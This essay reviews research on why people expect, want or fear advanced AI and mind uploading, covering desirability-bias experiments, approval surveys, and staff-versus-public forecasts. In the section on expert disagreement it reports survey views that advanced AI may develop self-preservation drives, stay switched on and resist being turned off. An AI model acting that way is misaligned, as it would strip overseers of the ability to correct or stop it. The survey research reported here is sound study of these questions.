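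A bigger problem is that Maes's list was about mind uploading, a proposed way to survive death. People can expect human-level AI without thinking it will save them, and some expect it to kill them. Armstrong and Sotala also didn't report whether older people expected shorter waits than younger people who made predictions at about the same time. That comparison would be a better test, because it could detect a weak influence of age as well as a perfect match.

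### Wishful thinking in the laboratory

Psychologists can test the influence of hope more directly by giving people a reason to want a particular outcome. *Desirability bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. In a 1953 experiment, Francis Irwin asked people to guess whether the next card from a small pack would be marked. They said yes more often when a marked card would win them a point than when it would lose them one, although the odds were the same.

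Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments in 2007 and found a clear effect of wishes in card games of this kind, but little good evidence of it elsewhere. In later experiments, Windschitl and his colleagues found that wishes changed people's yes-or-no predictions much more than their estimates of probability. Someone who thinks the chances are about even but has to answer yes or no has little reason not to pick the outcome they want.

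Hopes and fears may change people's answers to surveys about the future without changing their estimates of likelihood. Suppose two people both give mind uploading a 50 per cent chance, but one longs for it and the other dreads it. If asked whether it will happen, the first may say yes and the second no. A researcher would record a disagreement, even though both give it the same chance.

Paying people to be accurate doesn't remove the bias. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey promised American football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a game. Even for $50, fans picked their favourite team far more often than neutral fans did. Guy Mayraz asked people to predict wheat prices from charts of past prices. He made some of them "farmers", who would earn more if the price turned out high, and others "bakers", who would earn more if it turned out low. The farmers predicted higher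 prices than the bakers, and a larger reward for accuracy did not shrink the difference. Mayraz's participants were estimating a price rather than answering yes or no, so wishes sometimes seem to affect more than which answer people choose when both look equally likely.

These forecasts were proved right or wrong soon afterwards, whereas a prediction that the Singularity will arrive in 2045 can't be checked for decades. Long-range technology forecasts may therefore be at least as biased, but this is a guess. Football fans also know which result they want, while many people both hope for advanced AI and fear it, so it isn't obvious which way their wishes would push their estimates.

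### Flattering predictions and paranormal belief

People also find a prediction about themselves more credible when it is good news. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people play an investment game and then showed them predictions about their future as investors. The predictions supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and a personality test, but the researchers had made them all up. A randomly chosen half of the participants received good predictions, and the rest received bad ones. Those with bad predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid on a seven-point scale, whatever the supposed source.

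The predictions were fictitious, so neither version had better evidence behind it. But wishful thinking may not explain the whole difference, because most people probably already thought they were reasonably competent with money, and an unfavorable prediction also contradicted that belief.

Pattie Maes, who drew up the original list of uploading predictions, was one of the researchers. The researchers also measured participants' belief in the paranormal, with scores ranging from 15 to 95. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.02 in how valid the AI's predictions seemed, or about 0.8 for a 40-point difference. People who trusted the astrological predictions more also tended to trust the AI's more. The researchers found no evidence that people with a more analytical thinking style were harder to convince.

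The participants were judging predictions an AI system had supposedly made about them, not predictions about the future of AI, so this result doesn't show that believers in the Singularity are superstitious. Part of the pattern may also come from people who give high ratings to everything, since they would score high on astrology, AI and the paranormal alike.

### Fear and feelings about the Singularity

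Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans about the Singularity itself. On scales from 1 to 5, respondents agreed more with fearful statements (3.38 on average) than with positive ones (2.61).

People with warmer feelings about the Singularity also had more favourable attitudes to AI in general (a correlation of 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). More fearful people had less favourable attitudes (−0.30). Religious people and people who couldn't program expected worse consequences from a Singularity, but both links were weak.

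These answers concern approval of a Singularity. Respondents said whether it would create jobs or make people lonelier, but not whether they thought it would happen. One statement about fear mixes approval with likelihood, because it expresses concern that AI will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable. A person might disagree with it because they would welcome such a machine, or because they think nobody will ever build one.

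One result is weak evidence that expectation mattered. When Coelho and colleagues analysed fear and feelings together, the link between fear and attitudes reversed. Among people with equally warm feelings about the Singularity, the more fearful ones had *more* favourable attitudes to AI. Perhaps people who expect AI to become very powerful both fear it and value it more than people who consider it overrated. But fear and feelings were strongly correlated (−0.58), and separating two such measures in a small sample can easily produce a spurious reversal.

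### Who approves of mind uploading

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) studied reactions to a short story modelled on one by Moravec. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy each cell's function to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Across four studies, 952 participants judged whether the scientist had done something wrong.

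People who cared more about moral purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned him more. People who were anxious about death and people who knew more science fiction approved more. The researchers also tried versions of the story in which the mind went into an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and concluded that such details did not explain their results.

The finding about death anxiety supports only part of Proudfoot's suggestion that people believe in uploading because they are terrified of dying. In the story the upload works, so readers never had to consider whether it could. Someone might approve of the scientist's choice and still think real uploading has only a 1 per cent chance of working.

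Older people condemned uploading more than younger people did, according to a passage quoted in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a LessWrong post. This fits the suggestion less well, because if the hope of rescue were the main reason for approval, people with less time left might be expected to approve more. But older people may differ from younger ones in many other ways, such as how much science fiction they have read.

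The same research group also linked approval of mind upload to Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, in *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021). Laakasuo told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that the group still could not explain why sexual disgust kept predicting disapproval.

Approval of uploading also varies with belief in an afterlife. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave a similar story to 1,007 people and measured moral approval from 1 to 7. Approval averaged 4.58 among people who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among believers. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, whatever they believed about death. One interpretation is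 that uploading appeals most to people who have no other hope of living on, which roughly fits Geraci's comparison with religion.

Laakasuo and colleagues also describe earlier research that did measure expectation. It found that highly religious people rated immortality through medicine as less plausible than less religious people did. They may have doubted it because they didn't need it. But a belief in souls can also be a *reason* for doubt, because someone who thinks a person is more than a body will not expect doctors to make people immortal by repairing bodies.

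### Fans, students and human enhancement

*Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed* (Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues, 2024) measured support for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. The 6,840 participants were mostly fans of Japanese animation, Star Wars or "furry" art, which depicts animals with human traits. The comparison group was 327 students at a Texas university. Participants rated five statements from 1 to 7, including one about uploading their minds to a supercomputer before death.

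| Group | All | Men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Wars fans | 4.77 | 5.00 | 4.48 |
| Furries | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.47 |
| Anime fans | 4.12 | 4.24 | 3.74 |
| Students | 2.89 | 3.32 | 2.78 |

Gender explains little of the gap, although the students were mostly women and the fans mostly men. Male Star Wars fans scored 1.68 points higher than male students, and the difference among everyone else was 1.70. Gender accounted for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in scores.

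It is less clear that being a fan caused the difference. The students came from a particularly conservative part of the United States, and Brooks and colleagues did not ask which of them were also fans. Furries scored nearly as high as Star Wars fans, although their fandom isn't based on science fiction. People who like the idea of changing their body or identity might be drawn to both the furry fandom and transhumanism. Here again, the statements were about what people supported, not what they thought would happen.

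Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?*, came closer to separating the two. They described eight ways of improving the mind to 257 German speakers, from memory training to brain implants and uploading. Participants said whether they would use each one, whether it was likely to exist in the future, and whether it would work for them.

Younger people and people interested in science fiction were more willing to use the methods. Intelligence did not predict willingness once the researchers accounted for age. Conscientious people were less willing to use the more invasive methods, such as drugs, gene editing and uploading. On average, participants rated their willingness to upload themselves at 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 4.66 for memory training.

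Participants also answered a question about how likely the methods were to exist, but the published analysis covers only whether their traits predicted acceptance of the methods.

### A comparison with alien intelligence

Researchers have measured belief more directly on another speculative question, whether intelligent life exists beyond Earth. *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) reports a November 2025 survey of 6,114 people recruited through social media, 95 per cent of whom said that such life probably or definitely exists. In an earlier survey of 521 experts in astrobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth, 58.2 per cent agreed that intelligent life likely exists there.

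The respondents had chosen to take part in a survey about aliens, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the public believes. A survey of 24 countries found that 47 per cent of people believed in alien civilisations. The differences between believers and doubters within the sample are more useful. Exposure to material about UFOs was the best predictor of belief. People also believed more strongly if they were curious, did not think humans were special, or had little trust in institutions. Anxiety about the unknown was almost unrelated to belief.

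Science fiction made no detectable difference to people's own beliefs once the researchers had accounted for these other factors. By contrast, people interested in science fiction are reliably more likely to approve of uploading and enhancement. The contrast is suggestive, but nearly everyone in the alien survey was a believer, which left little variation to explain.

Eldadi and colleagues then told the respondents what the experts thought and asked them again. Among those who had taken in the figure, the share who answered "definitely exists" fell from 60.5 to 55.7 per cent, but hardly anyone stopped believing. The researchers saw this as resistance to expert opinion. That seems too strong, because learning that 58 per cent of astrobiologists share one's view is a reason to be less certain but not to stop believing.

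### How attitudes filter information

Attitudes may also affect forecasts indirectly, by changing how people interpret new information. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, suited the test because more than 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

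Polls had shown that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it, and some researchers inferred that others would too once they learned more. Kahan and colleagues suspected that people would instead react according to their values. In December 2006 they surveyed about 1,850 American adults and sorted them by two sets of values. "Individualists" want society to leave people and markets alone, while "communitarians" put collective interests first. "Hierarchs", unlike "egalitarians", are comfortable with differences in rank.

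About 1,500 participants read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs in random order, one about possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and one about possible dangers, such as harmful particles and invisible spying devices. Everyone then rated whether the risks or the benefits were greater on a four-point scale, with higher numbers favouring the benefits.

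| Participants | Definition only | With both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

On average, the information made no difference. But hierarchical individualists who had read it were more favourable than those who hadn't, while egalitarian communitarians who had read it were less favourable. Among people who hadn't read it, hierarchical individualists scored 0.08 points lower than egalitarian communitarians, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Among those who had, hierarchical individualists scored 0.24 points higher.

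Different priors about nanotechnology can't by themselves explain why the groups moved in opposite directions. The sceptic and the enthusiast who read the same news about AI also had different priors, but both moved in the same direction. The groups must therefore have given the two paragraphs different weight. That isn't necessarily irrational, because people who distrust industry may take a warning about untested particles more seriously, and may have good reasons for their distrust.

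Answering the question also required a value judgement. Two people could agree on how likely nanotechnology is to lead to invisible spying devices and still disagree about whether better medicine is worth the loss of privacy. Kahan and colleagues didn't ask how likely any of the developments were, so their experiment shows that values affect judgements of risk and benefit, but it doesn't show whether they affect forecasts. The changes were also small, at 0.16 points in each group, though they came from only two paragraphs.

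Among people in the experiment who had read only the definition, 81 per cent of those who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But those who knew about it were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology can hardly explain. Reading the two paragraphs did not make newcomers more favourable on average either. Much of the gap therefore looks like a selection effect, in which people who worry less about risks are more likely to read about new technology.

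### Wanting a technology and expecting it

Most of the research on hopes, fears and personality has measured the wrong thing for explaining belief in the Singularity:

| Study | What participants judged | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho and colleagues | The Singularity and its consequences | Approval |
| Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018 | A scientist who uploads his mind | Approval |
| Laakasuo and colleagues, 2023 | A scientist who uploads his mind | Approval |
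| Brooks and colleagues | Cloning, uploading and other enhancements | Approval |
| Grinschgl and colleagues | Eight ways of improving the mind | Both, but the published predictors are for approval |
| Kahan and colleagues | Risks and benefits of nanotechnology | Approval |
| Lee and colleagues | Predictions about their own investing | Belief, but not about future technology |
| Eldadi and colleagues | Whether intelligent aliens exist | Belief, but not about technology |

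The little evidence available suggests that dispositions predict whether people want a technology better than whether they expect it. In the American survey about uploading and terraforming, men approved of these technologies more than women did but were no more likely to expect them. Science fiction is similarly associated with approval of uploading but not with belief in aliens. The finding about religion and medical immortality is evidence against this pattern. These results come from different people answering different questions, so comparing them is a weak test.

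There is also a statistical reason why a fear might correlate less with expecting a technology than with wanting it, even if hope does shape belief. Suppose that fear of death correlates at 0.3 with wanting mind uploading, that wanting it correlates at 0.4 with expecting it, and that fear affects expectation only through wanting. The correlation between fear and expectation would then be 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. Researchers would need about 540 people to have a good chance of detecting this. A study the size of Coelho's would probably miss it, and researchers might wrongly conclude that fear has no effect on what people expect.

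The quickest way to learn more would be to reanalyse the data that Grinschgl and colleagues have published, to see whether the traits that predicted willingness to use uploading also predicted thinking it likely to exist. With 257 participants, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so this would reveal only large differences between a trait's correlations with willingness and with perceived likelihood. A larger survey could ask the same people how much they want a technology, how likely they think it is by a fixed date, and how much they know about it.

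Even a strong correlation between wanting a technology and expecting it wouldn't show that wanting leads to expecting, because people may lose interest in a technology once they decide that it is impossible. To test whether wanting affects expectations, researchers could promise half of a large group £50 if an AI system reaches a specified milestone within a year, and promise the other half £50 if none does. Everyone would then estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached and earn a reward for accuracy. If the first group gave higher probabilities, the likely reason would be that they wanted the milestone to happen.

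In this design, people with the first voucher could state a low probability to make sure they earned something whatever happened. The researchers could largely prevent this by tossing a coin afterwards to decide whether to pay each person for the voucher or for the forecast.

Fifty pounds is a much weaker incentive than the hope of escaping death, which experimenters cannot give people. But a diagnosis of a fatal disease gives someone a powerful new reason to want life-saving technology, without giving them any new information about how soon it will arrive. Researchers could follow many people for years and compare those who received such a diagnosis with similar people who stayed healthy. If the diagnosis made people think mind uploading was more likely, that would be much stronger evidence for wishful thinking than any list of predicted dates.

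## Why people who work on AI expect more from it

People who build AI expect much more from it than the public does. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked its staff and a large sample of Americans mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults.

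### Agreement about the present

The survey firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults, and 1,334 Anthropic staff from all departments answered an internal poll. Both groups predicted when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not employers used it. The table combines figures from Sacher and colleagues with figures from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report on the study. The last two rows leave out Americans without jobs.

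| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over 50% |

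The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, especially on the harder tasks, but disagreed about how fast it would improve. For each task, between 19 and 40 per cent of US adults thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2 per cent of staff.

The gap between 91 and 39 per cent probably exaggerates how much the groups differ in confidence. Suppose people name a date by 2030 only if they think success by then is more likely than not, and the probabilities they assign typically vary by 10 percentage points around their group's average. Average probabilities of about 63 and 47 per cent would then produce the two results. If the probabilities varied by 20 points, the averages would be about 77 and 44 per cent. The answers about people's own work don't have this problem, because respondents gave a quantity, and the groups were far apart there too.

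The two surveys also differed in method. In a detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Park (2026) explains that the public could answer "don't know" but staff could not, although staff could skip questions. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Counting them would have lowered the 39 per cent to between 31 and 34. The public sample also came from an online panel that people had chosen to join, so it missed adults who don't use the internet. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44 per cent.

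Staff and the public seem to reason in similar ways about the effects of better AI, but from different starting assumptions. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Most staff expected US unemployment, then 4.2 per cent, to exceed 12 per cent in 2030, while most American workers expected 8 per cent or less. These results don't explain why the assumptions differ. Staff may expect more from AI because they use it more, because they know more about it, because the company attracts people who already expected a great deal, or because they have something to gain from expecting more.

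### How much daily use explains

Americans who used AI regularly at work expected more from it than those who had never used it. The figures below show how many in each group expected AI to be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030.

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| US adults who have never used AI at work | 28% |
| US adults who regularly use AI at work | 56% |
| Anthropic staff | 96% |

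Even if using AI caused the whole difference between the two groups of Americans, it would account for only 28 of the 68 points between people who had never used AI and Anthropic staff. Occupation doesn't explain the whole gap either. Anthropic employs few drivers, mechanics and factory workers, who expected AI to take over the smallest share of their work. But even Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do only 33 per cent of their own work by 2030. The regular users among them expected 40 per cent, still far below the staff's 75.

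"Regular use", however, can include both someone who has a chatbot tidy up a few emails and someone who supervises a team of AI agents all day. Among Americans who used AI at work, 26 per cent said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic staff. The remaining gap might have been smaller if the researchers could have compared staff with outsiders who used AI just as intensively.

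Expectations may also affect who uses AI. People who expect a lot from it have more reason to try it, and people who think it is overrated have less reason to persist after a bad first experience. Some of the 28-point gap between users and non-users may therefore have existed before the users first tried a chatbot.

For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) asked users of its AI system, Claude, how much of their work AI could do now and how much they expected it to do in a year. It linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. According to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*, people who delegated more to Claude expected it to take on a larger share of their work. But the *increase* people expected over the year was similar in occupations where AI can do a lot and occupations where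 it can do little. Anthropic called expectations about the pace of progress "strikingly consistent" across groups (quoted in The Decoder).

So heavy use may raise people's estimates of how much AI can do for them without making them expect faster improvement. That would not explain the difference between staff and the public, who agreed about the present state of AI but disagreed about how fast it would improve. The evidence is limited because everyone in the survey had already chosen to use Claude, and a year is a short time over which to compare expectations.

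### What staff can see that others can't

Anthropic staff can often try models before release and have larger budgets for using them. NDTV quotes the company as saying it surveyed them because they are the "people closest to the technology". If this access gave them a better idea of what AI can do, they would probably rate its present abilities more highly than the public does. They didn't on the harder tasks, which TecnoAndroid takes as a sign that privileged access cannot explain the gap in expectations.

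That conclusion goes too far, because knowing how quickly something has changed is different from knowing its current state. Two people may both think AI can do a quarter of a certain job. If one has watched the figure rise from 5 per cent in a year, and the other believes it has been about a quarter for some time, the first has a much better reason to expect rapid change. Two groups may also reach the same figure for the present on different evidence. Some of the public may credit AI with abilities they have only heard about, while staff judge from systems they have tested.

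Anthropic's staff have seen rapid change at work. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes a companion report in which the company found that its AI agents began working more hours than its employees in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in research. The staff's median estimate was that AI already did 51 per cent of the work needed to build a leading AI model and would do 95 per cent by 2030.

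It is less clear whether this experience is a good guide to the rest of the economy. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, argues in IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the overall economy in adopting AI, so changes there may show what is coming elsewhere. But the effect varied widely even within Anthropic. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer rose about fivefold, deals per salesperson rose 1.7-fold, and invoices processed per accounts employee rose 1.4-fold. Someone generalising from the engineers would therefore expect a much faster transformation than someone in the accounts department might. The fivefold rise in code changes also doesn't necessarily mean five times as much useful software.

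Sacher and colleagues favour an explanation of this general kind. They think that staff and the public have had different experiences of what AI can do, and doubt that the two groups hold different theories of the labour market. The groups' similar reasoning about unemployment supports that doubt. It is little evidence that their experiences differ, because people who joined the company with high expectations could reason about unemployment in the same way.

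### Who joins in the first place

Someone who thinks AI will soon stop improving has little reason to apply to a company that is trying to build extremely powerful AI, and the company has little reason to hire someone who considers its purpose a fantasy. New employees could therefore expect much more from AI than the public does before they have learned anything from the job.

A third set of respondents gives some idea of how large such a selection effect could be. Anthropic put a short version of the questions on its website, and 23,075 visitors from 146 countries answered within 48 hours. The researchers fed five of each person's answers into an economic model. These covered AI's future abilities, how widely people would use it, how independently it would work, how much time it would save and how hard it would be for displaced workers to find new jobs. The model calculated how fast the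 US economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right.

| Group | Implied US growth in 2030 |
|---|---|
| US adults | 5.4% |
| Visitors to the website | 12.5% |
| Anthropic staff | 17.1% |

The visitors' figures were about 60 per cent of the way from the public's to the staff's, although hardly any visitors can have worked at Anthropic. Most of the difference between the public and the staff seems to go with being interested enough in AI to take an AI company's economics quiz. The interest may not have come before the expectations, and knowledge may also have played a part, since such people probably use AI more and read more about it. But neither inside access nor an Anthropic salary can explain the visitors' high figures.

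The model calculated these growth rates from respondents' answers, and few respondents would have named them if asked directly. The typical American's answers imply growth more than double the 2.2 per cent that the US economy achieved in 2025. According to Park, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between staff and the public.

A selection effect also doesn't mean the belief is unfounded. Some people apply to AI companies because they studied the evidence early and found it convincing. Their high expectations would then come from knowledge they acquired before they joined.

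### Money and colleagues

Employees who own shares in an AI company gain financially if AI succeeds, and the share price depends heavily on what people think AI will be able to do. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that Anthropic went public valued at $1.5 trillion, after telling investors that its models would soon match or exceed top human experts in most professions. The company had about $1 trillion in financial commitments to meet over the following decade. Desirability bias, which led Mayraz's "farmers" to predict high wheat prices, could easily affect what employees who own shares predict about AI.

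The staff's gloomy expectations about unemployment aren't clearly against their interests, even though few people hope for mass unemployment. Truthdig points out that the company's expected profits depend on AI doing work that people now do for wages. An employee with shares could therefore want AI that can replace workers and still regret the unemployment that follows.

Staff didn't overrate AI's present abilities on the hard tasks, though people with a product to sell might be expected to. This is more telling, but it is still fairly weak evidence, because investors pay mostly for future earnings and anyone can check claims about the present.

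Colleagues can influence people's expectations even when no money is involved. Where almost everyone expects rapid progress, a doubter may find it awkward to disagree, or may simply hear few opposing arguments. It is suspicious that so few staff thought AI would never manage one of the tasks. But they disagreed much more about the near future. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #191* that 58 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and agrees with another commentator that the share should have been over 95 per cent. If staff were only repeating the company's official optimism, they would probably have agreed more closely on the earlier date too. A survey of their opinions can't settle whether they were right, which has to be judged from forecasting records.

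### Experts outside the companies

If salaries and shares were the whole explanation, academics who study AI should expect no more from it than anyone else. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as AI that "creates many jobs", "acts according to moral concepts" or "considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true.

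A survey of academics and the public measured likelihood separately from approval. On average, the academics rated the AI scenarios as more likely than the public did. They also saw less risk and more benefit in the scenarios, and viewed them more favourably. People can therefore expect more from AI without working for an AI company, although academics may depend on enthusiasm for AI in other ways, such as when they apply for grants.

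The experts' approval differed from the public's partly because the experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Risk counted half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgements, but only a third as much in the experts'. If a change to a scenario added one point of benefit and two points of risk, a member of the public would feel no better or worse about it (1 − 2 × ½ = 0), while an expert would like it slightly more (1 − 2 × ⅓ = ⅓). Two people could therefore agree on what AI will do and how risky and useful it will be, and still feel differently about it.

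The averages can't show whether the academics expected more *because* they liked AI more, but the individual scenarios could help. If they thought only the pleasant scenarios were more likely, wishful thinking would be a natural explanation. If they also thought AI was more likely to come to see people as a threat, a better explanation would be knowledge of the technology or a general belief in its power.

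A larger survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that AI experts and the public differed much more clearly in their feelings about AI than in their expectations of it (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The experts were 1,013 people who had written papers for, or spoken at, any of 21 AI conferences. The public sample was 5,410 adults whom Pew had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Both groups answered in the second half of 2024.

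| | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Feelings** | | |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| **Expectations over 20 years** | | |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |

The experts were consistently more favourable than the public. They were less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, but much more likely to expect it to reduce the number of truck drivers. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer cashiers. The public was more likely to foresee losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. These answers don't fit a simple scale from expecting little of AI to expecting a lot. An expert may think AI will be very powerful and will also create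 new jobs, and a member of the public may fear for teachers' jobs without believing that AI could teach well.

News reports tend to merge answers about what people expect from AI with answers about how they feel about it. For instance, *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders and everyone else*, published by The Next Web, describes a growing disconnect between expert optimism and public anxiety. Optimism and anxiety are both feelings about AI, and someone can be anxious because they expect it to succeed.

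The experts also disagreed among themselves. Among experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women in the public. If knowledge of AI led people to a single conclusion, the gap between men and women should have been smaller among experts, but it was larger. At universities, 60 per cent of experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts in private business. This could be because companies pay the experts in business, because those experts know the companies better, or because people who distrust companies prefer to work at universities.

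### Two camps among the experts

People called "experts" also know quite different things. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements about advanced AI, and Field looked for statements that people tended to accept or reject together.

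People fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner than the other group did. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

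These tendencies don't divide the experts neatly. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate the risk of it. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent because people can exaggerate a real danger.

Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from research on AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Another was *scalable oversight*, which means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. About 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (Field's summary says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly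 well.)

People who knew these ideas worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of those unfamiliar with it. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals, compared with 41 per cent of those unfamiliar with it.

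Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That would support the view that people often doubt predictions because they haven't studied them. But concern may also lead to familiarity. Someone already worried about AI has a reason to read about how it might go wrong, and will come across the term "instrumental convergence" early on, while people who find the subject silly won't read that far. Field's survey was cross-sectional, so it can't show whether the concern or the familiarity came first.

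The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it explains about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. A few safety researchers could account for much of the correlation, since they know the concepts from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried. Field recruited most of them through one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered those questions.

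The seven safety researchers can strongly affect the results in a sample this small. On the five-point scale for whether people overstate the risks, they averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27. If they also scored two points higher than the academics for familiarity, and familiarity typically varied by 1.3 points across the sample, the difference between the groups would produce a correlation of about −0.16 between familiarity and scores on this scale across the whole sample, even if familiarity and worry were unrelated within each group.

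Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to. Safety researchers don't clearly know more in general either, since they were slightly less familiar than the others with standard ideas in machine learning. A sceptic could equally claim that worry about AI comes from knowing too little about how current systems work.

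Field's survey also included an experiment, which avoids the problem that people choose what they learn about. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

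Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not clearly have more effect than the magazine article. Field sees this as a sign that people's views of AI are robust and that they may find it hard to update their beliefs. But the experiment was too small to support much of a conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. By the usual rule of thumb, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point on a five-point scale, such as from "neutral" to "agree". The ratings from before the reading make smaller changes detectable, but a passage that takes less than five minutes to read would still have to be remarkably persuasive to have a visible effect. Reading a short passage also isn't the same as learning a subject. The result is compatible with both explanations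 of why familiarity and concern go together.

### Before and after joining a laboratory

Researchers could learn much more by following people as they enter the field. An AI company could ask everyone who applies for a job what they expect from AI, and ask them all again eighteen months later, including the people it turned down. Suppose the results looked like this:

| Expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | On applying | Eighteen months later |
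|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got a job | 80% | 93% |
| Applicants who were turned down | 80% | 86% |

If 39 per cent of the public expected such a discovery when these people applied, 41 points of the gap would have existed before anyone started work. The new staff then moved by 13 points, but the rejected applicants moved by 6 over the same period, perhaps because of news everybody could read, so working at the company would account for only about 7. The fairest comparison would be between people who were only just hired and people who only just missed out, because they should be similar in other ways. Panels that question the same experts repeatedly can show how their views change, but only after they have become experts.

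Those 7 points would still combine the effects of knowledge, daily use, money and the influence of colleagues. Studying people who leave the company could help separate these effects. They keep most of what they learned but lose daily contact with colleagues, and some sell their shares. If their expectations fell soon after they left, knowledge would be an unlikely explanation for the rise. But some people leave because they have changed their minds, so researchers would need to know what they expected well before they resigned.

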